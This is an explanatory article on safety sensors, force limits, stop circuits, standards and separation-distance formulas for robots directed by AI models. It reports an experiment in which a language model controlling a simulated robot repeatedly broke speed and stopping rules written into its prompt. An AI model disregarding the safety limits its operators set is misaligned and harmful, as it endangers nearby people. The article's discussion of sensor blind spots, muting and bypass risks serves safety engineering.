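# Safety Sensors, Force Limits and Hardware Stops in Robots Directed by AI Models

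## What the safety layer does and where it sits in the robot

A learned model usually controls robots that take instructions in ordinary language. This model is a neural network, trained on text, images and often recordings of robot movement, that interprets the instruction and the scene and chooses the robot's actions. Such models make mistakes that are hard to predict, such as missing a person at the edge of the camera image or picking up the wrong object. Many of these robots therefore also have a non-learned safety layer of sensors, logic and actuators, which limits or stops the robot by fixed rules and never uses the learned model's output as evidence of safety.

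The parts of the safety layer come from factory robotics and predate language models. Laser scanners detect people, limits on force and torque keep collisions mild, and stop circuits cut power to the motors. The layer responds only to quantities that engineers can measure and test against a threshold, while the model chooses the task.

### One instruction, from words to motor current

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to "clear the workbench". The learned model first turns the sentence into steps, such as picking up the mug and putting it in the tray. How much more the model does depends on the design. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's current arrangement, in which one model plans the steps and a second converts images and language directly into motor control. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty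 and Kraus, 2026) describes a humanoid at Fraunhofer IPA, a German applied-research institute, where a language model instead calls ready-made skills (move the hand, grasp, walk forward) and sets the speed of each as a percentage of the maximum.

If the robot has a separate motion planner, the planner then computes a joint path that avoids everything on its map of the scene. A model that outputs motor commands does much of this work itself. In both designs, the motor controller receives a stream of target positions or speeds, compares them with the measured joint positions, often about a thousand times a second, and calculates a torque for each motor. Power electronics called drives convert these torque commands into current. The commands don't include the original instruction or identify what the gripper is holding, such as a mug or a knife.

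The safety layer can intervene at several points between the model and the motors. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the area around the bench and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Its signal should run on its own wiring to a safety controller, a small computer that executes only fixed rules. When someone comes too close, the safety controller slows or stops the robot, regardless of any targets still arriving from the model.

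A force limit acts at the joints. If the arm presses somebody's wrist against the edge of the bench, the torque rises above what the movement requires, and the joint electronics stop the arm once the torque passes a threshold. This works without a sensor that recognises the wrist, but only after the arm has touched it.

The stop circuit acts at the bottom of the stack, where it prevents the drives from producing torque while brakes hold the arm up. Designers normally wire it so that motion needs a continuous "go" signal, which means a cut cable stops the robot. The circuit can carry out both protective stops, which a safety function triggers, and emergency stops, which a person triggers by pressing a button.

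Anyone judging an existing robot should check whether any of these signals passes through the computer that runs the learned model, because the model may not reliably enforce safety rules. In the Fraunhofer experiment, Bajrami and colleagues wrote five rules into the language model's prompt and left the model to query the sensors and call the stop itself. The rules were modelled on the protective measures in the industrial robot standard and included a limit of 30% speed when a person is within 1.0 m and a halt within 0.5 m. Over sessions of 100 commands with synthetic sensor readings, GPT-4o-mini broke the rules outright up to 13 times in a session, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at or near zero.

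Those models are small and by now old, and no physical robot moved, so the counts are a poor guide to current systems. The stopping delay and the choice of camera matter more, because a better model would not change them. The benchmark allows 500 milliseconds for a stop after the camera disconnects, to cover the round trip to a cloud server, and an arm travelling at 1 m/s covers half a metre in that time. The camera is also not safety-rated. Bajrami and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a disconnected camera triggers a stop and no rule depends on the camera's accuracy. This seems inconsistent with their own distance rules, which use readings from the same camera. A camera that stays connected and reports 1.2 m when the person is at 0.4 m would trigger nothing. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that fixed monitors should enforce the hard limits.

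Moving those limits out of the model still leaves semantic hazards, which are dangers that depend on what an object, person or situation is, and not only on positions, speeds and forces. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of an arm that carries a cup of water over a laptop. The arm can avoid every collision and still ruin the laptop if the cup spills.

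### How reliable a stop has to be

Engineers specify the safety layer as a list of safety functions. Each function pairs a protective action with its trigger, for example "stop the arm if a person enters this zone". It needs a sensor, some logic and something that acts on the motors. The function's reliability grade applies to all three together, whereas the grade on a scanner's data sheet covers only the scanner.

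A safety function's PFH is its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would not act when needed, so a fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count. ISO 13849-1 groups PFH into performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 groups it into safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3.

| PFH, dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
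| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

The chain's rate of dangerous failure is the sum of its parts' rates, because the safety function fails if any part fails. For example, a scanner at 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a safety controller at 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and a drive shut-off at 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ (invented but realistic values) total 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is inside the band for PL d, although two of the three parts would reach PL e on their own.

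At the weak end of PL d, 10⁻⁶ per hour, a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would lose the safety function about once every 250 years. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would see about four losses a year. A loss hurts someone only if a person needs the protection before anybody notices the fault. The PFH also doesn't measure whether the specification is right, so a reliable scanner can meet PL d even if it is set to monitor the wrong area of floor.

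Designers reach a given performance level (PL) largely through the number of channels. A single-channel design has one sensor path, one logic unit and one switch, and a dangerous fault in any of them disables it. A two-channel design has two paths, each able to stop the robot alone, and the logic compares them and stops the robot if they disagree. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate of λ per hour and a test every T hours finds any failed channel, the pair fails at roughly λ²T per hour. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a yearly test (T = 8,760), the pair's rate is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the PL e band. One channel alone would be in the PL c band.

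This holds only if nothing disables both channels at once, but a power surge or a shared software error can do so. ISO 13849-1 therefore classifies architectures into categories in addition to using the PFH. Categories B and 1 are single-channel, category 2 adds periodic self-testing to a single channel, and categories 3 and 4 require that no single fault defeats the function, which usually means two channels.

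The 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, required PL d with category 3 for all safety-related control functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition largely drops this requirement and sets a separate default for each safety function. The default is PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop and for the function that holds the robot to reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s), but only PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop. The protective stop has the stricter default because people rely on it every time they approach the robot, whereas the emergency stop is a backup that already depends on somebody noticing trouble. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment.

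For an assessor, a change in the documentation requirements may matter as much as the levels themselves. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 standard requires the robot's manual to state the PL, SIL, PFH and response time of every safety function, along with its diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous faults that self-tests catch) and its hardware fault tolerance (how many faults it can have and still work).

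### Which standards apply

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator who builds the robot into an application with a gripper, a workpiece and people nearby. According to IBF Solutions, both parts became harmonised standards under the EU Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so a machine that follows them is now presumed to meet the directive's safety requirements that the standards cover.

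Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Class I covers robots with a manipulator mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. Class I safety functions need PL b or SIL 1. A robot that exceeds any of the three limits belongs to Class II and needs PL d or SIL 2. The easier Class I requirements apply only to slow robots, since an arm moving at 250 mm/s takes four seconds to cross a one-metre bench. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall in Class II.

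ISO (2025) covers fewer robots than the buyer of a general-purpose machine might expect from the title "industrial robots". It excludes medical robots, household products and service robots to which the public has access. It only partly covers an arm on a mobile platform, because Part 2 excludes the hazards of the platform's travel. Part 2 also excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, such as acids or molten metal, so a robot that clears laboratory benches could meet every clause and still need a separate assessment for the contents of the bottles it handles.

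Other standards cover some of what ISO 10218 leaves out. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO has a working draft, ISO 26058-1, for other industrial mobile robots. ISO 13482 covers personal and commercial service robots, and its 2014 edition is due for replacement. iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 13482* records that the final draft entered formal approval in July 2025, and ISO still listed it in the approval phase in mid-2026.

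Robots that must balance, especially humanoids, fit none of these standards well. In the case for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, explained that ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. The gap matters because cutting power, the usual last resort, creates its own hazard. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone, so its emergency stop has to run a controller that keeps it upright or brings it down safely.

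ISO listed the planned standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation in mid-2026. Two votes normally follow, one on a draft international standard and one on the final draft, and ISO (2026) requires approval by at least 75% of the national bodies voting each time. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, expected publication around May 2028 on a 36-month schedule. The standard will cover only the robot itself, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A separate project will develop a second part on integration. Someone specifying a humanoid for a factory in 2026 has to build the safety case from a risk assessment and borrow from related standards.

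### What developers have put on their robots

AutoRT, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, is an early example of a system whose layers are publicly described. It gathered training data in office buildings. A vision-language model described what each robot could see, a language model proposed and filtered tasks, and the robot attempted one. Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) reports 77,000 trials over seven months, with up to 20 robots running at once.

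The first safeguard was a "robot constitution", a set of rules in the prompt that barred tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Google DeepMind wrote that such prompting "alone cannot guarantee safety", and added two measures from classical robotics. The arms stopped automatically when the force on their joints passed a threshold, and every active robot stayed within sight of a human supervisor who had a physical switch to deactivate it.

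The constitution acted on the choice of task, the force stop acted at the joints, and a person had to operate the switch. Neither the force stop nor the switch slowed a robot as somebody walked up to it. The force stop required contact, and the switch required the attention of a supervisor who, according to *AutoRT* (2024), watched three to five robots at once. The announcement gives no performance level for either measure. They may have been enough for a supervised research project, but they would be weak evidence that a robot could work safely among people who are not watching it.

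Google DeepMind's newer robots use a learned model to react to an approaching person. Parada writes that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, can better detect people nearby, call safety tools and bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, and that the company combines its AI safeguards with traditional physical ones. The company's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, was written for the preceding version and calls the equivalent feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It adds that the models have not been tried on every make of robot and that users are responsible for operating them and their equipment safely. An integrator should therefore treat the model's stop as a useful addition to a protective stop that has its own sensor and performance level (PL).

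Certified hardware for that lower layer is on sale. Mantis Robotics (2026), an American manufacturer, announced in February that its MR-1 arm, which senses nearby objects and moves at up to 10 m/s, had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all its safety functions at PL d. The claim comes from the company's own press release, which names SGS Fimko as the certifying body. ISO 10218-1 covers the arm as delivered. Whoever adds the gripper, the workbench and the language model still has to assess the complete application under ISO 10218-2.

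## Choosing a sensor that detects people without a learned model

Most mobile robots that share a floor with people detect them with a safety laser scanner. Newer devices use sound, radio waves or electric fields, and each has its own blind spots.

### How a safety laser scanner works

The scanner sends out short pulses of infrared light and times their return. The distance to the reflecting object is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an object 4 m away produces a delay of about 27 nanoseconds. A rotating mirror sends each pulse in a slightly different direction, and the measurements all lie in one flat plane, usually at about shin height on a mobile robot. The scanner described in SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) covers 275° of this plane and leaves the 85° behind it unmonitored.

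An installer draws a protective field inside the plane, for example a rectangle that reaches 2 m ahead of the robot. On every turn of the mirror, the scanner compares each measured distance with the distance to the edge of the field in that direction. If the measured distance is shorter, something is inside the field, and the scanner switches off its safety output. The installer can also draw a larger warning field, which might switch on a lamp or slow the robot. SICK gives the warning field no performance level and rules out using it for safety. If the protective field is long enough only for a robot that has already slowed down, a separate protective field has to trigger the slowdown.

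A scanner's object resolution is the width of the narrowest object it reliably detects. Resolution gets coarser with distance because the beams spread. At 4 m, the gap between beams half a degree apart is 35 mm. SICK offers settings from 30 mm to 200 mm. Omron specifies 70 mm for a safety zone of 4 m, which is enough to detect an adult's lower leg but could miss a hand. Detecting a hand would require a finer setting and usually a shorter field.

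Dust in the air can also reflect a pulse, so the scanner signals a stop only after it detects an object in several scans in a row, which engineers call multiple sampling. Suppose that dust causes a false reading in one scan in 100, that successive scans are independent and that each takes 30 ms. Two false readings in a row then occur about every five minutes, three about every eight hours and four about every 35 days. Real dust lingers for longer than one scan, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

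Multiple sampling also delays the stop. In Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series*, the response time rises from 60 ms with two scans to 480 ms with 16. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 10 cm in 60 ms and 77 cm in 480 ms, so the designer has to lengthen the protective field to match.

The scanner signals a clear field by keeping a voltage on two separate output wires. An object in the field, an internal fault or a loss of power removes the voltage, and the safety controller stops the robot if the voltage drops on either wire. A wire that touched a 24-volt supply could keep its voltage even after the scanner switched the output off. To detect this fault, the scanner regularly switches each output off for less than a millisecond and checks that the voltage falls. The safety controller ignores such short pulses.

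These electrical tests wouldn't reveal that somebody had knocked a scanner out of position. To detect this, SICK lets the installer store the outline of a fixed object, such as a wall. The scanner switches off every safety output if the measured outline no longer matches.

### What the safety rating adds to a lidar

An ordinary lidar, which robots use to build maps, can work on the same optical principle as a safety laser scanner. The main difference is what the manufacturer guarantees. The microScan3 measures out to 40 m for its warning fields, but its PL d rating applies only up to 4.0 m or 5.5 m, depending on the variant.

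Inside that shorter range, a safety scanner has to detect an object of a stated size and darkness within a stated time. Keyence specifies objects that reflect as little as 1.8% of the light and move at up to 1.6 m/s. Mapping lidars normally come with typical accuracy figures instead of these worst-case limits. If a mapping lidar's electronics freeze, the navigation computer may keep using the last scan it received, whereas a safety scanner has to detect the fault and switch off. Some robots use one safety scanner for both mapping and safety, which affects how independent the safety layer is.

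### Ultrasound in three dimensions

The ADAR One, a sensor from the Norwegian manufacturer Sonair, scans a volume instead of a flat plane. It emits pulses of sound at 65 to 85 kHz, above human hearing, and a small array of receivers picks up the echoes. The delay of each echo gives the distance, and the differences in its arrival time across the array give the direction. According to Sonair's *ADAR One user manual*, the sensor does this 13 to 18 times a second and compares the resulting points with a three-dimensional protective zone.

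Sonair advertises a range of 4 m and a field of view of 180° by 180°, but its certified safety function covers less. It detects legs up to 2.5 m away within 60° of the sensor's axis, and torsos up to 3 m away within 75°. The advertised response time of 112 ms is for the fastest setting, and the slowest takes 539 ms.

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) supports the rating, listing SIL 2, PL d and category 2. It gives the PFH as 1.50 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The trade press, including Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*, repeats the company's figure of "below" that value, but a designer should use the value itself. If four sensors around a robot all belong to one safety function, they use up 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the 10⁻⁶ per hour that PL d allows, and the controller and drives add to that total. The certificate applies to hardware version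 1.3.5 with software version 2.0.0, so a buyer should check both versions on the delivered unit.

exida's failure rates show how much this single-channel design depends on its self-tests. Of 2,951 dangerous failures expected per billion hours, the tests catch 2,801. The remaining 150 make up the whole PFH. Category 2 also falls short of the 2011 robot standard, so an assessor should check which edition an existing robot follows. Sonair also lists a demand rate of four per hour beside the reliability values. People in a busy aisle could easily trigger more stops than that, and an integrator should ask what the figure assumes.

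IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensors, defines detection in optical terms, so it didn't suit an ultrasonic sensor well. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, said in *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026) that the company had adapted the tests for sound with the help of IEC 62998, a specification that isn't tied to one technology. Sonair's *EU Declaration of Conformity* lists IEC 62998, but exida's certificate doesn't list it among the requirements assessed. Anyone who wants to know how closely the acoustic tests represent real people could ask for the assessment report.

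### Radar, depth cameras and sensing skins

Radar measures distance from radio echoes. Dust and darkness hardly affect it, and it can work from behind a thin plastic cover. It measures direction less precisely than a laser, and metal shelving can reflect the waves, causing false detections where nobody is standing. Many radars also rely on movement to detect people, so someone standing still is harder to detect.

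Texas Instruments (2025) describes a radar layout in which the robot slows when a person enters a yellow zone and stops when they enter a red one. The company sells the radar chip, but the performance level and response time apply to the finished sensor, so the integrator has to get both from the sensor's manufacturer.

A 3D time-of-flight camera lights up the scene with infrared and measures a distance at every pixel. *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (Švarný, Straka and Hoffmann, 2018) used a depth camera to measure the gap between a person and a small humanoid robot, but such cameras had no safety rating at the time. Certified models have since appeared, though one of them, SICK's safeVisionary2, reaches only PL c, one level below the default for a protective stop.

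Cameras also lose their view as the arm and a person get close, because each hides the other. This becomes a problem at about 50 cm, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021). A sensor skin on the arm avoids the problem because it moves with the surface that might hit someone. But a pressure-sensitive skin responds only on contact, so the arm has to move very slowly.

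A capacitive skin can detect a person before contact. Its electrodes create an electric field, and a nearby human body, which is large and conducts electricity, changes the field measurably. Small or non-conductive objects change it much less, so the skin might detect an operator's arm but miss the plastic crate in their hands.

The short range of a skin limits how fast the arm can move. Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculate that an arm moving at 5 m/s, which reacts in 4 ms and stops in 100 ms, must detect a person about 24 cm away, not counting any allowance for sensor error. This looks too optimistic, since it assumes that the arm stops within 5 cm, which would take a deceleration of about 25 times gravity. Steady braking over 100 ms takes 25 cm and raises the total to about 44 cm. An arm whose skin detects a hand at 20 cm couldn't safely move that fast.

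The much faster Mantis MR-1 also senses people from the arm itself. Mantis Robotics counts 47 safety functions on it, compared with 17 on the most common robots, but the count doesn't show how well the arm detects a person. The announcement doesn't give the sensing principle, the smallest detectable object or the response time. At its top speed of 10 m/s, the arm would cross its 900 mm reach in 90 ms, which is shorter than ADAR One's fastest response time.

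The company also credits "Physical AI" for the arm's safety but doesn't explain whether the detection depends on a learned model. A buyer who wants a safety layer without a learned model should ask for the SGS Fimko certificate and check its scope to see whether the detection depends on one.

| Sensor | What it measures | Rating and response time | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | Light delay in one plane | PL d (SICK); 60–480 ms (Keyence) | Anything above or below the plane; transparent objects |
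| ADAR One | Sound delay in a volume | PL d, SIL 2, category 2; 112–539 ms | Fur and other soft clothing; sharp edges; corners of the zone close to the sensor |
| Radar | Radio echoes in a volume | Depends on the finished sensor | People standing still; clutter near metal |
| 3D time-of-flight camera | Light delay at each pixel | PL c (safeVisionary2); response time depends on the model | People hidden by the arm or its load |
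| Pressure-sensitive skin | Contact | Depends on the product | Everything before contact |
| Capacitive skin | Change in an electric field | Depends on the product | Distant, small or non-conductive objects |
| Mantis MR-1 | Distance to nearby objects | PL d (maker's claim); response time not announced | Not announced |

### What a working sensor can still miss

A fully working scanner can miss a person whose coat is too dark, and the PFH doesn't count such misses. Detection tests have to cover them, but manufacturers publish little about these tests. Sonair tested ADAR One with a 70 mm cylinder for legs and a 155 mm cylinder for torsos, each wrapped in two layers of corduroy to imitate clothing. The manual gives neither the number of trials nor the number of misses. The cylinders represent people older than 14, so the results don't cover small children in shops or hospital corridors.

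An integrator can run further tests on site, but it takes many trials to show that misses are rare. As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no misses, the integrator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Thirty trials without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of 10%, and it takes about 3,000 without a miss to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

A scanner at shin height locates people by their legs, so it doesn't detect how far they lean over the scan plane. If someone stands with their shins 1 m from a robot arm and reaches 85 cm towards it, their hand is 15 cm from the arm, but the scanner still measures 1 m. Sandven used a similar example to promote his own product to Wessling, and the geometry is correct. Designers compensate by making the protective field longer, which takes up more floor space.

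ADAR One removes only part of this extra distance. It can detect the leaning torso, but the limb test doesn't show that it can detect a wrist, which is usually thinner than the test's 70 mm cylinder. Sonair's example for a fixed robot arm still includes 850 mm for a person's reaching arm in its separation distance of 1,309 mm.

**Dark, shiny and transparent surfaces.** A very dark surface may return too little light for a laser scanner to detect. A polished one can reflect the beam away, so the scanner receives no echo or measures a longer path to another object. A steel trolley at an angle could therefore appear farther away than it is, or not appear at all. SICK also warns that its scanner doesn't detect transparent objects, such as a sheet of glass carried by a person.

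Sound reflects well from glass and is unaffected by darkness. However, fur and other soft materials absorb it, and a box with one corner towards the sensor returns only a faint echo because its flat sides reflect the sound away.

Weak echoes also make multiple sampling slower than the response time listed in the data sheet. If a fur coat returned a strong enough echo from only half the pulses, at random, four detections in a row would take 30 pulses on average, or about 1.7 seconds at 18 pulses a second. Sonair lists 278 ms for this setting. It requires extra tests where people are likely to wear such clothing.

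**Dust, temperature and airflow.** Dust on the front of a laser scanner weakens the light, and dust in the air can cause false readings. ADAR One, which measures distance with sound, monitors its own surface for dirt and water droplets and switches off its outputs if the buildup could impair detection. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the measured distance changes by about 2% for every 10°C. If an installer sets the sensor for 20°C and the hall cools to 0°C, a person 2.5 m away appears about 10 cm farther off. Sonair tells installers to enter the lowest temperature that can occur, so that any error makes people appear closer. Using the sensor in strong airflow, for example from an industrial fan, requires Sonair's written approval.

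**The robot's own body and load.** A large box in the gripper hides whatever is behind it from a sensor on the robot, whether the sensor uses light or sound. Sensors on the arm also detect the arm, so the software has to ignore those readings. In *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays* (2019), Kumar, Arora and Sahin fitted three rings of eight small laser rangefinders to an industrial arm. Each rangefinder covers 25°, so a ring covers at most 200° and leaves gaps between its sensors.

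The software predicts where each beam should hit the robot or a fixed object and discards readings close to the predicted distance, so it would also discard readings from a hand at that distance. If the robot carries a load that isn't in its geometric model, the load registers as an obstacle and the arm stops. This is especially troublesome when a learned model chooses the objects, because engineers can't model every load in advance.

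Sonair advertises a palletising robot with ADAR One on its arm, so that the protective zone moves with the arm. The manual limits the sensor's rotation relative to nearby objects to 30° per second. If the sensor turns with the base of the arm, a half-turn between two pallets must take at least six seconds. An integrator should check this limit before planning faster cycles.

### Switching a zone off for pallets

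Some openings have to let pallets through while keeping people out, and an ordinary protective field would stop the robot for every pallet. Muting suspends the safety function while a pallet passes. It typically starts only when two or more simple light sensors near the opening trigger in an order and within a time that fit a pallet but not a walking person. A pallet 1.2 m long on a conveyor moving at 0.3 m/s takes four seconds to pass. Anyone who squeezes in beside it during that time goes undetected, so designers usually add fixed barriers that leave no room for a person.

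An exclusion zone is a part of the monitored space that the sensor always ignores, for example because a post stands there. Sonair warns that an object in an ignored area can hide a person standing behind it, even if that person is inside the protective zone. Anyone assessing an installed robot should therefore check what stands in each exclusion zone and what could be behind it.

The signal to mute a protective stop should come from rated sensors through the safety controller. If a learned model could trigger muting when it recognised a pallet, the robot would lose its protective stop whenever the model misclassified a person as a pallet. Sonair requires any signal that selects a protective zone to have the same performance level as the safety function, which a learned model can't normally reach.

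In one of ADAR One's two coding schemes for selecting a zone, Sonair forbids setting 0 because a completely severed cable produces the same signal. If the cable were cut, the sensor would switch to that zone without indicating a fault.

### The cost of stopping for every object

Sonair states that its ADAR technology "does not do object classification", and neither does a safety laser scanner's protective field. Both detect only that something is present, so a chair, a hanging cable or a box that the robot has just put down stops the robot just as a person would. Sandven told Wessling that a humanoid has to distinguish people from objects and that a certified sensor is an obvious part of doing so. But ADAR One can help only by confirming that a space is empty. The distinction has to come from another system, usually learned person detection.

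A sensor's inability to classify objects is also an advantage, because the sensor can't misclassify a person as something harmless. A learned detector may fail to recognize someone who is crouching, facing away or wearing a costume, but that person still reflects light and sound.

The time the robot loses depends on how often objects enter the field and how long each stop lasts. Suppose 40 objects an hour enter the field with no person nearby. At five seconds a stop, the robot loses 200 seconds, or almost 6% of the hour. If someone has to walk over and press a reset button each time, which might take 30 seconds, it loses 20 minutes.

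The reset may still be necessary. ADAR One automatically switches its output back on 0.5 to 1.0 seconds after the zone clears, and Rockwell Automation lists restart delays of 2 to 60 seconds for its scanners. Automatic restart is reasonable when the sensor covers the whole danger area. If it covers only the entrance, it no longer detects a person who has walked through, and the robot could start moving while they are inside.

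False stops are probably harder to avoid on a robot that takes open-ended instructions. In a conventional robot cell, engineers know where every fixture stands and can draw the fields around it, but a robot that tidies a room keeps moving things into its own path. Larger exclusion zones would reduce false stops but create more places where the sensor can miss a person.

Sonair warns that frequent false stops may lead operators to bypass the sensor. A trial period before the final set-up helps, because ADAR One also sends its measured points to a computer over a separate data connection. The integrator can use these points to locate the objects that caused the stops, then move a shelf or reroute the robot before changing the protective zone.

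## Setting the speed and the distance from people

Once sensors detect a person, speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot early enough that it comes to rest before the person can reach it. To set up SSM, an engineer calculates the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time.

### Deriving the distance term by term

The distance is the sum of six terms:

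S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person and a robot arm move straight towards each other. The arm keeps its speed during the reaction time T_r, while the sensor, safety controller and drives respond, and then brakes for the stopping time T_s. The person keeps walking throughout.

- S_h is the distance the person covers, v_h × (T_r + T_s), where v_h is their walking speed.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, v_r × T_r, where v_r is its speed.
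- S_s is the robot's stopping distance. Under even braking the robot averages half its speed, so S_s = v_r × T_s / 2.
- C is how far a part of the body can reach past the edge of the detection zone before the sensor responds.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021) write the first three terms as integrals of speed over time. The simple products of speed and time hold only if the person walks at a steady speed, the robot doesn't accelerate during the reaction time, and it brakes evenly.

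For an illustrative robot, take a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, a stopping time of 0.40 s, a robot speed of 1.0 m/s, a stopping distance of 0.20 m, a reaching allowance of 0.85 m and a total uncertainty of 0.10 m:

- S_h = 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) = 0.88 m
- S_r = 1.0 × 0.15 = 0.15 m
- S_s = 0.20 m
- C = 0.85 m
- Z_d + Z_r = 0.10 m
- S = 2.18 m

The person's walking and reaching make up 1.73 m of this, and the robot's own travel only 0.35 m.

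The formula first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 moves it to Annex L, which is normative, so an integrator who claims to follow the standard must use it. The instruction handbook must also state the stopping distances and the number of people for which the integrator designed the monitoring.

### Checking the reaching allowance

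The value of C comes from a more general standard, ISO 13855:2024, *Safety of machinery*, which covers the placement of protective devices on all kinds of machines. The 2024 edition replaces the older term "intrusion distance" with "reaching distance" and the symbol D_DS.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula for a moving hazard as S = (K × T) + D_DS + S_M + Z. K is the person's speed, T the total response time, S_M the distance the hazard moves and Z an extra distance to allow for effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes. With the values above, K × T is 0.88 m and S_M is 0.35 m, and the total is again 2.18 m. If the two standards disagree, the robot standard takes precedence because it is more specific.

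In the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, C for a horizontal field was 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the field's height above the floor, with a minimum of 850 mm. The 0.85 m in the example is this minimum, which applies only to fields at least 875 mm high. For a scanner at 200 mm, C would have been 1.12 m, which raises the distance in the example to 2.45 m.

The 2024 edition uses fixed values for this kind of approach, as Markus Erdorf of the sensor manufacturer Leuze explains in Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025). For an upright field, the engineer uses the largest of the distances for reaching over, through and under it. Reaching over can require up to 1.2 m. An integrator should therefore look up C for the actual sensor position instead of copying 0.85 m from an example.

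A sensor that monitors a volume can reduce C if it reliably detects arms. ISO 13855 has no specific instructions for such volumes, so DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance association, worked through an example with a sensor mounted above an industrial robot. The monitored cylinder has to end above the floor so that the sensor doesn't detect the floor as an obstacle. DGUV warns of a risk if the gap between the cylinder and the floor exceeds 200 mm. According to Erdorf, the new edition of ISO 13855 also lowers the limit that prevents people from crawling under a light grid, from 300 mm to 200 mm.

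### Which input matters most

The table doubles and halves one input at a time. The row for robot speed keeps the original example's braking rate of 2.5 m/s², so the stopping time and distance change with the speed.

| Input | Distance if doubled | Distance if halved |
|---|---|---|
| Robot speed (1.0 m/s) | 3.57 m | 1.64 m |
| Person's speed (1.6 m/s) | 3.06 m | 1.74 m |
| Reaching allowance (0.85 m) | 3.03 m | 1.76 m |
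| Stopping time and distance (0.40 s, 0.20 m) | 3.02 m | 1.76 m |
| Reaction time (0.15 s) | 2.57 m | 1.99 m |
| Position uncertainty (0.10 m) | 2.28 m | 2.13 m |

Robot speed matters most because it affects three terms. A faster robot travels farther while it reacts, needs more room to brake and takes longer to brake, which gives the person more time to walk. Doubling v_r but leaving T_s at 0.40 s and S_s at 0.20 m gives a distance of 2.33 m, which is 1.24 m too short. On a mobile robot, v_r also has to include the speed of the base. If the base drives at 1.0 m/s while the arm swings forward at 1.0 m/s, the gripper approaches the person at 2.0 m/s.

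ISO 13855 fixes the person's assumed speed at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a moving arm. According to Pilz, the engineer first calculates the distance using 2.0 m/s. If the result exceeds 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate using 1.6 m/s, but must then keep the distance at 500 mm or more. The higher speed therefore matters mainly for short-range sensors, such as a sensor skin on the robot's arm.

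Reaction time is often the easiest input to improve, although it looks less important in the table. Every extra 100 ms adds 26 cm to the required distance, since the person and robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. Changing a scanner setting that takes 200 ms longer than necessary could save half a metre of floor without slowing the robot. Pilz says to use the highest of ten measurements of the total response time T. An average would be too short for about half of all stops.

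Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed that a given distance allows. With the example's values, the robot may move at 1.0 m/s if the person is 2.18 m away, but only at 0.36 m/s if the person is 1.5 m away. At 1.19 m, the permitted speed is zero.

### Fixed zones, speed ramps and body tracking

The simplest form of SSM is a fixed zone around the robot's base. The engineer sizes it for the arm's full reach and top speed, so the robot stops for a person on one side even when the arm is working on the other.

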